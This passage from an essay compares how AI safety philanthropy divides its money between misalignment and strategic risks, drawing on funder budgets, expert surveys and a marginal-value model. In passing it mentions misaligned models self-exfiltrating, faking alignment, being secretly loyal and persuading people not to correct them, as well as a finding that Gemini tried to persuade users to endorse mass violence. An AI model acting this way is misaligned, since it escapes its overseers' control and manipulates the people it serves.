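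Open Philanthropy then commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to run the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, researchers contacted 229 people they had reason to think knew the subject, and 107 (47%) answered. The main questions concerned 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a single project. A comparable goal in global health would be developing a better malaria vaccine. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each goal and suggested others. They also described their overall plan for getting through the arrival of transformative AI, predicted when it would arrive and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe.

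Rethink Priorities put a summary of the results in a shared folder instead of publishing it openly, and set rules on how readers could pass the information on. At first people had to request access, but later anyone with the link could open the folder. The survey soon became dated because it came just before the release of ChatGPT. One of the people who ran it later wrote that events since then had changed the field so much that the report might seem to have "some odd omissions". It is most useful as a record of what specialists thought before most governments and voters took an interest in AI.

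A second survey suggests that experts agree more about what AI companies should do than about grand strategy. GovAI's *New Survey* (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Fifty-one experts replied, and GovAI reported broad agreement on many practices. The disagreements Muehlhauser described may have remained, since two people can agree that companies should test their models carefully and still disagree about whether the government should slow AI development. But the survey suggests that a funder can support some governance work, especially work that makes companies take precautions against misalignment, without first settling the larger arguments.

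### The fear of encouraging bad laws

In 2016, Karnofsky had a more specific worry that people paid to think and talk about misuse would have a reason to attract as much attention as possible to it, which could lead governments to regulate AI too early. He thought regulation then would probably be unhelpful or harmful, because existing AI systems posed few risks and did a lot of good. It might also push research underground or abroad.

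Public alarm could hurt alignment research too. Karnofsky wanted top machine-learning researchers to take a leading role in that research, and he feared that those who opposed regulation would become hostile to any discussion of risk. He had approached 35 researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had spoken to 25. Most seemed broadly supportive of his plans, but few had thought much about the risks. A careless campaign about misuse could have alienated the people the funder most needed for technical work.

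Karnofsky partly answered this worry himself. He argued that AI risk had already attracted so much attention, some of it exaggerated, that premature regulation was possible whatever Open Philanthropy did. He thought credible experts could improve the debate, even if they concluded that governments should do nothing for the foreseeable future. He was therefore open to funding institutions that would analyse when regulation made sense.

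This reason has weakened more than any other. Coefficient Giving now openly asks for policy proposals detailed enough for lawmakers to debate and carry out. Some advocates make the opposite complaint, that too little money goes into getting laws passed. The 2026 post *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that the AI industry is winning most legislative fights because its opponents hardly take part in them. One of its examples is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 after heavy lobbying.

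Political division is the remaining risk. Longview Philanthropy refused to consider partisan proposals or those meant to influence elections, and it warned applicants that work on power concentration "could be misinterpreted and politicized". If a grant about government abuse of AI caused a political dispute, funding it through a separate programme might keep the dispute from spreading to grants for laboratory research. That protection is limited, since journalists and politicians can easily see that both grants came from the same funder.

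### A danger that few people work on

In 2017 Dewey considered the whole field neglected because hardly any other funders had entered it. Longview now makes this case for one danger, AI-enabled concentration of power. *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, by the programme officer who launched Longview's call, says this may be "one of the most important and neglected problems the world faces". The call describes the area as new and says too few people work on it directly.

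Neglect matters to a funder because the first people in a field can usually take on its easiest and most important problems. If each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good, an extra $1 million would do about ten times as much good in a field that has $10 million as in one that has $100 million. The smaller field would then be the better choice even if its problem were only a fifth as important, but not if it were a twentieth as important.

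The assumption can fail in a very small field. New money may do little if nobody is qualified to use it, or if researchers are too scattered to build on each other's work. Longview tried to address this with separate career funding, offering to pay for postdoctoral posts, independent study, time away from teaching and the costs of moving into the subject. Dewey had planned to attract PhD students to alignment research in much the same way.

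Other donors have also begun to worry about the power of AI companies. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit 500 million to curb AI developers influence*, the Humanity AI coalition, which includes the Omidyar Network, plans to pool its money in a fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. This makes it harder to claim that philanthropists are ignoring who controls AI, though a foundation can oppose the influence of AI companies without studying extreme power concentration. Neglect is still a good reason for a separate programme on that narrower danger, but a much weaker reason to separate governance as a whole, which now has its own specialist institutes and funders.

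### What a narrow call gains

A call for proposals limited to one subject can keep a small field from losing most of the funding to a larger one. If ten times as many alignment researchers as specialists in power concentration applied to a general fund, and their proposals were equally good on average, about ten of every eleven grants would go to alignment, even with unbiased reviewers. Longview avoided this by limiting its call to work on a specific way AI could concentrate power, or on a defence against it.

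If the proposals were equally valuable, a general fund could fairly give ten grants in eleven to alignment. Reserving money for the smaller field makes sense only if a grant there has extra value that a reviewer comparing individual proposals would miss, such as helping to develop experts who will write better proposals later. This reason for separate funding therefore depends heavily on the field being neglected, and it should weaken as the field grows.

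A strictly defined subject also makes proposals easier to compare, because reviewers can ask each applicant how the project would reduce one danger and notice when the explanation is weak. Longview kept its boundary somewhat flexible. It allowed defences that were not specific to AI, since courts and legislatures restrain many kinds of power, and applicants could propose work outside the twelve priority areas, though with less chance of success. Coefficient Giving runs several AI calls at once and sends applicants to whichever fits their proposal best.

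Not every funder specialises. The Transformative AI Fund from EA Funds covers both fields. It tries to decide quickly and expects most of its grants to achieve little. A founder with an unusual idea can apply there without deciding which field the idea belongs to. This approach suits small early grants, where a mistake wastes little money, better than large ones that need detailed review by specialists.

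### Dangers that fall between programmes

The main argument against separation is that no one may end up responsible for some dangers. A reviewer of technical grants might reject a project because it seems to be about politics, while a reviewer of policy grants might reject it because it seems to be about machine learning. Both decisions could be sensible, but the work would never happen.

Funders already cover several borderline dangers, so the problem is less serious than it first appears. Longview named secretly loyal models as a priority. Coefficient Giving's governance call covers the policies of leading AI companies, including how they test their models, so it could include work on hasty releases. The call also mentions malicious misuse, which would include terrorism, and Coefficient Giving also has a biosecurity programme.

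Model specifications are a better example of a gap. In these documents, a developer sets out how its models should behave, including whom they should obey and when they should refuse. A good specification could reduce misalignment by making the developer's intentions clearer, and it could make a coup harder by forbidding the model to help with one. Writing a specification takes knowledge of training methods, law and ethics. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving listed work on better specifications among the important activities that lacked a significant project. It also listed missing security software and policy work in neglected countries.

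Coefficient Giving says that most useful activities lack a significant project mainly because funders don't receive promising applications for them. If that is right, merging the programmes would not help much, since a combined programme would face the same shortage. But funders influence what people apply for. Someone choosing a project will probably read the published calls first, and may drop an idea that fits none of them. Funders could remedy this with little effort by publishing a list of missing projects, so that founders know a funder wants the work even if no existing programme describes it.

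Separate programmes can also be slow to respond to each other's results. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that if technical researchers found accident risks fairly easy to prevent, people could turn their attention to misuse, and that if they found them hard to prevent, technical work would be even more valuable. In either case, the funder should move money from one programme to another. A senior person who oversees both needs to make that decision, because the head of a programme has little reason to announce that its problem has become less important.

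### Research and advocacy

Another criticism is that these funders prefer to fund research, whichever risk it concerns. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe philanthropy against extreme AI risks as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues. They trace this partly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which wrote much of the early work on the subject and saw the alignment of very capable AI as an extremely difficult technical problem. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes as social problems early on and built mass movements, while work on extreme AI risk has mostly remained a project of experts and wealthy donors.

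This history is a reason to doubt that the division of effort reflects only the size of the dangers. Grantmakers who used to be researchers can recognise a good research plan but may find it harder to judge a lobbying campaign, so they may unintentionally undervalue such campaigns. Advocates add that companies can ignore even excellent safety research unless a law requires them to use it.

Part of the reply is legal. American donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities from their taxable income, but those charities can do only limited lobbying and cannot take part in election campaigns. Another type of non-profit can lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible, and private foundations must follow burdensome rules when they support one. Large funders also worry that paying for attacks on particular companies would hurt their reputations. *If you want us to win* accepts that these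 constraints explain much of the preference for research, so it asks individual donors, who mostly don't face them, to fund lobbying instead.

One reader of the post replied that the law could not be the whole explanation, because several charities that campaign within the legal limits were also short of money. Another disputed the evidence that Coefficient Giving neglected policy. The post had counted only three policy grants among the 158 that the funder listed for 2025, and this reader named five more worth over $1 million each. The post's writer conceded that searching the list for the word "policy" was a poor method, but replied that all five recipients seemed to be charities, which can do little lobbying.

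Lobbying is also harder to evaluate than research. Other experts can check a published paper, but lobbyists work largely in private meetings, and several groups may claim credit for the same law. A cautious funder could reasonably ask for strong evidence before paying for lobbying, but may not know what good evidence looks like if no one on its staff has worked in politics.

Merging technical and governance grants would probably not solve this problem, because lobbyists would then compete directly with alignment researchers for the approval of grantmakers who mostly know research. A separate governance programme could give lobbyists a fairer hearing, provided that the funder hires people with political experience to run it.

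## How the money is divided, and how that compares with estimates of the risk

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, so its choices largely determine how the field's money is split. It reports its spending by type of work rather than by the risk it addresses, so readers have to estimate how much goes to misalignment and how much to strategic risk.

### The largest funder's budget

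Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, including $352 million committed in August.

Technical safety research has taken a growing share of the money. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), grants from the technical safety team rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, or from 27% of the totals above to 45%. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, attributed part of the increase to the 2025 call for technical research. He wrote that better AI had made safety experiments easier, so researchers now lacked money and colleagues more than they lacked useful questions.

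The governance team moved more than $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026), a job advertisement whose title abbreviates "global catastrophic risks". The funder's description of the $351 million doesn't mention governance, so that total may or may not include this money. The split depends on which reading is right:

| AI grants in 2025 | If the $351 million includes governance | If it leaves governance out |
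|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | $157 million (45%) | $157 million (32%) |
| Governance and policy | $140 million (40%) | $140 million (29%) |
| Everything else | $54 million | $194 million |
| Total | $351 million | $491 million |

Another figure falls between the two. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* put the division's expected spending for the year at more than $500 million. Biosecurity accounted for $65 million of that, which leaves at least $435 million for AI and a few smaller programmes. On either reading, though, the technical and governance teams directed nearly equal amounts of money.

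That balance may not have lasted. In 2026 the funder approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. The grant was the funder's largest ever for AI safety, and slightly more than its technical team gave in total in 2025. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base and the rest depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution wants to use AI to speed up research that could either give people much stronger reasons to trust an aligned system or reveal why alignment is hard. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

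Coefficient Giving also reported that its staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. A further $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Including Resolution, the three decisions total about $240 million for technical work. The largest recent grant that is hard to call technical safety is $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the pace of AI progress.

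Resolution plans to buy a great deal of computing power and to pay well above the usual rates for non-profits. A think tank needs less computing power, so it may be harder to spend $160 million on governance even if the two risks are equally serious. Several of these grants cover more than one year, so the $1 billion for 2026 is the amount promised, and grantees will spend some of it later.

### Teams organised by subject, and one by time

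The grants come from a division that also handles pandemics. Its teams don't correspond neatly to Dewey's two categories.

| Team | What it pays for | Risks it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI Safety | Research on making AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned | Mainly misalignment |
| AI Governance and Policy | Research, advocacy and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI | Both |
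| Capacity Building | Training, career support and communities | Both |
| Short Timelines Special Projects | Anything especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon | Both |
| Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness | Prevention of, and defence against, biological catastrophes, including ones that AI makes easier | Mainly deliberate misuse |

In late 2025 Coefficient Giving described a technical team of six people and a governance team of 11. That year's grants came to about $26 million per member of the technical team and about $13 million per member of the governance team. These figures are rough because both teams were growing, but they suggest that governance grants take more staff time per dollar. Judging by staff numbers would therefore make governance look like the higher priority, even though the two areas received almost equal funding.

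The governance team's vacancies show how much it covers. In 2026 Coefficient Giving sought a China specialist to support cooperation between China and the West, which is relevant to the risks of racing and war. It also sought an information security specialist to help protect model weights, prevent sabotage and give outside auditors safe access to models. That work could hinder a foreign government, a disloyal executive or a misaligned system.

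The Short Timelines team, led by Claire Zabel, focuses on the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon, rather than on a particular risk. A programme that trains PhD students for five years would be of little use if transformative AI arrived in two, whichever risk the students were studying. Zabel's team looks for projects that would still help in that case and that no other team is covering well enough. Besides making grants, it can do research, recruit founders, invest in companies or bring other organisations together. The other teams support a mix of work suited to early and late arrival dates.

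The funder does consider separate dangers when it sets priorities. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen named three that particularly worried them. The first was extreme misuse, by people designing biological weapons or by authoritarian governments entrenching themselves. The second was losing control of AI agents, and the third was change so rapid that institutions could not keep up and a crisis escalated by accident. Dewey would have called the second a misalignment risk and most of the rest strategic risks.

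But Berger and Oehlsen then sorted their grants differently, by whether the work helps people see what AI can do, prevents the worst outcomes, or builds expertise. Each category includes work on several dangers. The first, for example, includes both tests of whether models pretend to be aligned and tests of their skill in cyberattacks.

They also wrote that democracies should keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. This is a view about which strategic risk is worse. Someone who fears a race more than an authoritarian lead might spend the same governance budget quite differently.

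### What other funders support

Longview Philanthropy funds work on both risks. Its *About* page lists specialists in American policy, the verification of computing power, and digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences of their own. One grantmaker handles the theft, sabotage and "self-exfiltration" of advanced systems, in which a misaligned model copies itself out of the company. The same person judges proposals about self-exfiltration and about theft by human adversaries because similar security measures could stop either. Longview's call for proposals on extreme power concentration is unusual in covering only strategic risk.

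Macroscopic Ventures comes closer to specialising in strategic risk. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it is a non-profit that tries to prevent conflict, including conflict involving AI systems, and catastrophic misuse by malevolent or fanatical people. It also works on the welfare of AI systems. It planned to deploy up to $100 million in the year, according to its job advertisement *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*. That sum includes investments and animal welfare work, so it is not comparable with the roughly $30 million in grants Macroscopic made in 2025. Its past investments include early stakes in Anthropic. Owning part of an AI company may give a funder more influence there, but the funder also stands to gain when the company does well.

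The Alignment Project pays only for research on misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team ran this £30 million fund, and some of the team's members later helped found Resolution. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a potentially much bigger donor. It planned to give about $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include medical research and the economic effects of AI. Its programme on "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so it may be an awkward source of money for work that would limit the power of AI companies.

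The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, does not separate the two risks. Tallinn favours governance measures such as certification of data centres, limits on the speed of development, and off-switches, but these are meant largely to prevent a loss of control. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, who has sometimes worked for the fund, says it hires people from the field for a month or two to study applicants and recommend grants. Because these judges are temporary, the balance between the two risks can change from round to round without anyone deciding to change it.

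EA Funds also combines misalignment and strategic risk in its Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. It replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. Resolution's base grant is about three times that total.

| Funder | Scale | Relation to the two risks |
|---|---|---|
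| Longview Philanthropy | More than $60 million in 2025, across all its work | Both, with a separate call for power concentration |
| Macroscopic | About $30 million in grants in 2025 | Mostly strategic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million in 2025 | Both, with no line between them |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $1 billion planned for 2026, most of it outside AI safety | Both, with no line between them |
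| Alignment Project | £30 million | Misalignment only |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start | Both, with no line between them |

Some large donors focus mostly on other questions about AI. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes grants for democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education. Protecting democratic institutions could make a seizure of power harder, but these grants are not aimed at transformative AI in particular. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100 million through 2031, or about $20 million a year, for security and emerging technologies, including AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Counting such sums as funding for "strategic risk" would make the category look much better funded than it is.

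### Why the totals can't be sorted by risk

Misalignment's share of the $297 million that Coefficient Giving's technical and governance teams granted in 2025 depends partly on how governance grants are classified. If 90% of technical grants and 30% of governance grants were aimed at misalignment, its share would be 62%. If the governance figure were 70%, its share would be 81%. Both governance figures are reasonable guesses, since a law that makes companies test their models could count as work on misalignment, on racing or on misuse.

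Individual grants are often no easier to assign to one kind of risk or the other. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling a little over $1 million. The largest, $500,000, went to the research organisation FAR.AI to test whether models will manipulate people. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for such material. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

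These tests of persuasion are useful against both misuse and misalignment, because a person could use a persuasive model to spread propaganda, and a misaligned model could persuade people not to correct it. Another of the five grants pays for a public dashboard where researchers can compare test results from different laboratories, and assigning it to either risk would be arbitrary.

Training programs and security work have the same problem. A fellowship may produce one graduate who looks for hidden goals in models and another who drafts treaties, and the funder will not know for years how many graduates went into each kind of work.

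Adding up funders' totals creates further errors, because funders sometimes give money to each other or to the same projects. Resolution will pass some of its grant on to other alignment researchers. OpenAI's $7.5 million may already be part of the Alignment Project's £30 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A list that includes both FAR.AI's budget and its funders' budgets counts the same money twice.

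Some spending is private too. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, but Longview offers the full report only to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. Privacy can protect grantees who do sensitive work, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a fund that covers both risks neglects one of them.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

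A grant can be designed to serve both aims. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The money would support research, including safety research, and the board seat would give Open Philanthropy some influence over how a leading developer behaved. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

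In Dewey's terms, the research was aimed at misalignment and the board seat largely at strategic risk. Part of the $30 million grant bought influence, but nobody could say how much, so a single figure for spending on either category can mislead.

The arrangement looked different after OpenAI became one of the main companies racing to build advanced AI. It created a for-profit arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023, she was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. The board had the formal power to dismiss him but could not make employees and investors accept the decision.

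In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one reader wrote that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for public reflection on what had gone wrong. The case against the grant is that it gave money and respectability to a company that then intensified the AI race. OpenAI said in 2024 that its non-profit had raised about $135 million in donations, so the grant made up about a fifth of the total. The founders had announced pledges of $1 billion.

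The case for the grant is that OpenAI might have grown just as fast without it, with fewer people near the top who worried about catastrophic risks. Companies raised far larger sums from investors soon afterwards, so the lack of one donor probably would not have stopped OpenAI for long. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the grant. But the episode shows that a grant can support useful safety research and still make strategic risk worse, so a funder that judged this one only as alignment research would have missed much of what mattered.

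### How experts divide the risk

The risk is even harder to divide between misalignment and strategic causes than the money is, because many well-known estimates cover AI as a whole and the surveys that separate causes use different questions.

A 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came closest to Dewey's definition. He wrote to 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (38%) answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the average about 40%. When he asked how likely the same loss was because of too little technical safety research, the median was 20% and the average about 30%.

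One explanation for the gap is that some respondents expected disasters in which researchers had found a solution but developers did not use it. A company under competitive pressure might do this. Bensinger did not ask a matching question about seizures of power or war, so his results cannot show which risk the respondents thought was larger.

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett compared possible causes of an AI catastrophe in their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They approached 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely various scenarios were to be the explanation. Three scenarios involved systems pursuing the wrong goals, one was a war that AI had made worse, and one was deliberate misuse. The options also included other causes.

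Respondents disagreed widely about which scenarios were most likely, and most had little confidence in their own answers, so a funder could not have used the survey to justify putting nearly all its money into one category. The survey also did not measure the size of the risk, because respondents had to assume that the catastrophe had happened. Two people who put the total risk at 1% and 50% could have given identical answers.

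Both samples consisted of people who had chosen to work on these dangers, and people rarely do so if they consider the risk negligible. If alignment researchers tend to fear misalignment most and policy researchers tend to fear war or misuse, the result also depends partly on how many of each received the survey. Past funding affects those numbers, so alignment funding in 2017 could have made misalignment look more important in 2021.

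Katja Grace and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by surveying researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, whether or not they worked on safety. A total of 2,778 people took part in late 2023, about 15% of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group of respondents answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%.

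One cause of a disaster cannot be likelier than all its causes combined, so the two estimates are inconsistent. They came from different groups of people, and mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Subtracting one estimate from the other cannot give the strategic risk, because the result would be minus 5%.

The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. The average answer to the broader question was about 16%, but if the people who did not reply would have averaged half that, the average for everyone contacted would be about 9%. Grace and colleagues offered payment and revealed little about the topic in advance, which should have made it less likely that only worried people would reply, but these steps do not rule it out.

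The same researchers also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three percent said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said so of AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. These results show that many experts take strategic risk and misuse seriously, but they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. A person can be extremely concerned about surveillance and still think it very unlikely to bring permanent dictatorship.

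Forecasting specialists have produced much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups had months to exchange arguments, but the gap remained. Coefficient Giving has noted that subject experts have since predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters. That record is a reason to trust the experts more about how soon powerful systems will arrive, but weaker evidence about what those systems will do. The question covered extinction from any use or failure of AI, so the figures do not separate misalignment risk from strategic risk. They also exclude permanent dictatorship, which many people would count among the worst strategic outcomes even if everyone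 survived.

### Why money need not follow risk

Even perfect estimates of the two risks would not tell a funder how to divide its budget. The funder also has to know how much of each risk its money would remove:

reduction in risk = size of the risk × share of it that the money removes

Suppose that misalignment carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that $100 million would remove a hundredth of that risk, lowering it by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that strategic risk is 5%, and that the same sum would remove three hundredths of it, lowering it by 0.15 points. The funder should then spend the next $100 million on the smaller risk. If the money would remove two hundredths of the strategic risk, the two options would be equally good, and if it would remove one hundredth, spending on alignment would be twice as good.

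These figures apply to the next grant, not to the whole budget, because extra money usually does less as a field grows. Suppose that every doubling of spending on misalignment removes 1 percentage point of risk, and every doubling of spending on strategic risk removes 1.5 points. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to:

1 / spending on misalignment, and 1.5 / spending on strategic risk

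The next dollar does equal good on either risk when strategic risk receives one and a half times as much money as misalignment. A funder with $500 million should therefore spend $200 million on misalignment and $300 million on strategic risk, even though misalignment is the larger danger. If the funder divided the money in proportion to the risks, misalignment would get $333 million and strategic risk $167 million. The next dollar would then do three times as much good on strategic risk as on misalignment.

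Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to allocate money in this way, moving it between funds until an extra dollar does about the same amount of good in each. The method depends on the share of a risk that a grant removes, which is more uncertain than the risk itself. The surveys above include experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which differ several-fold, but no estimates of how much risk $100 million would remove. Side effects complicate the calculation further. If $100 million of alignment research also raised strategic risk by 0.02 points, its net benefit in the first example would fall from 0.1 points to 0.08.

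With so much uncertainty, a funder may reasonably support several approaches at once. Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was spreading its bets. An even split between technical and governance work could therefore reflect caution rather than a judgment that the two risks are equally large.

Budgets also depend on what there is to fund and how many grantmakers are free to assess it. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving said a good organisation might still be short of money because it wants more varied donors, its next project falls just below the funder's standard, or its request is waiting for someone with time to read it. If one team has a longer queue than another, the risk it covers will receive less money that year for reasons unrelated to its importance.

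Comparing the value of the next dollar can also undervalue fields that hardly exist yet. If no organisation works on a problem, extra money appears to achieve nothing, although recruiting a founder might achieve a lot. Berger wrote that many of the funder's best grants began this way and far exceeded its minimum standard. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a summer programme, run by students as a side project, that prepared software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first group and now takes around 100 at a time. It reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security.
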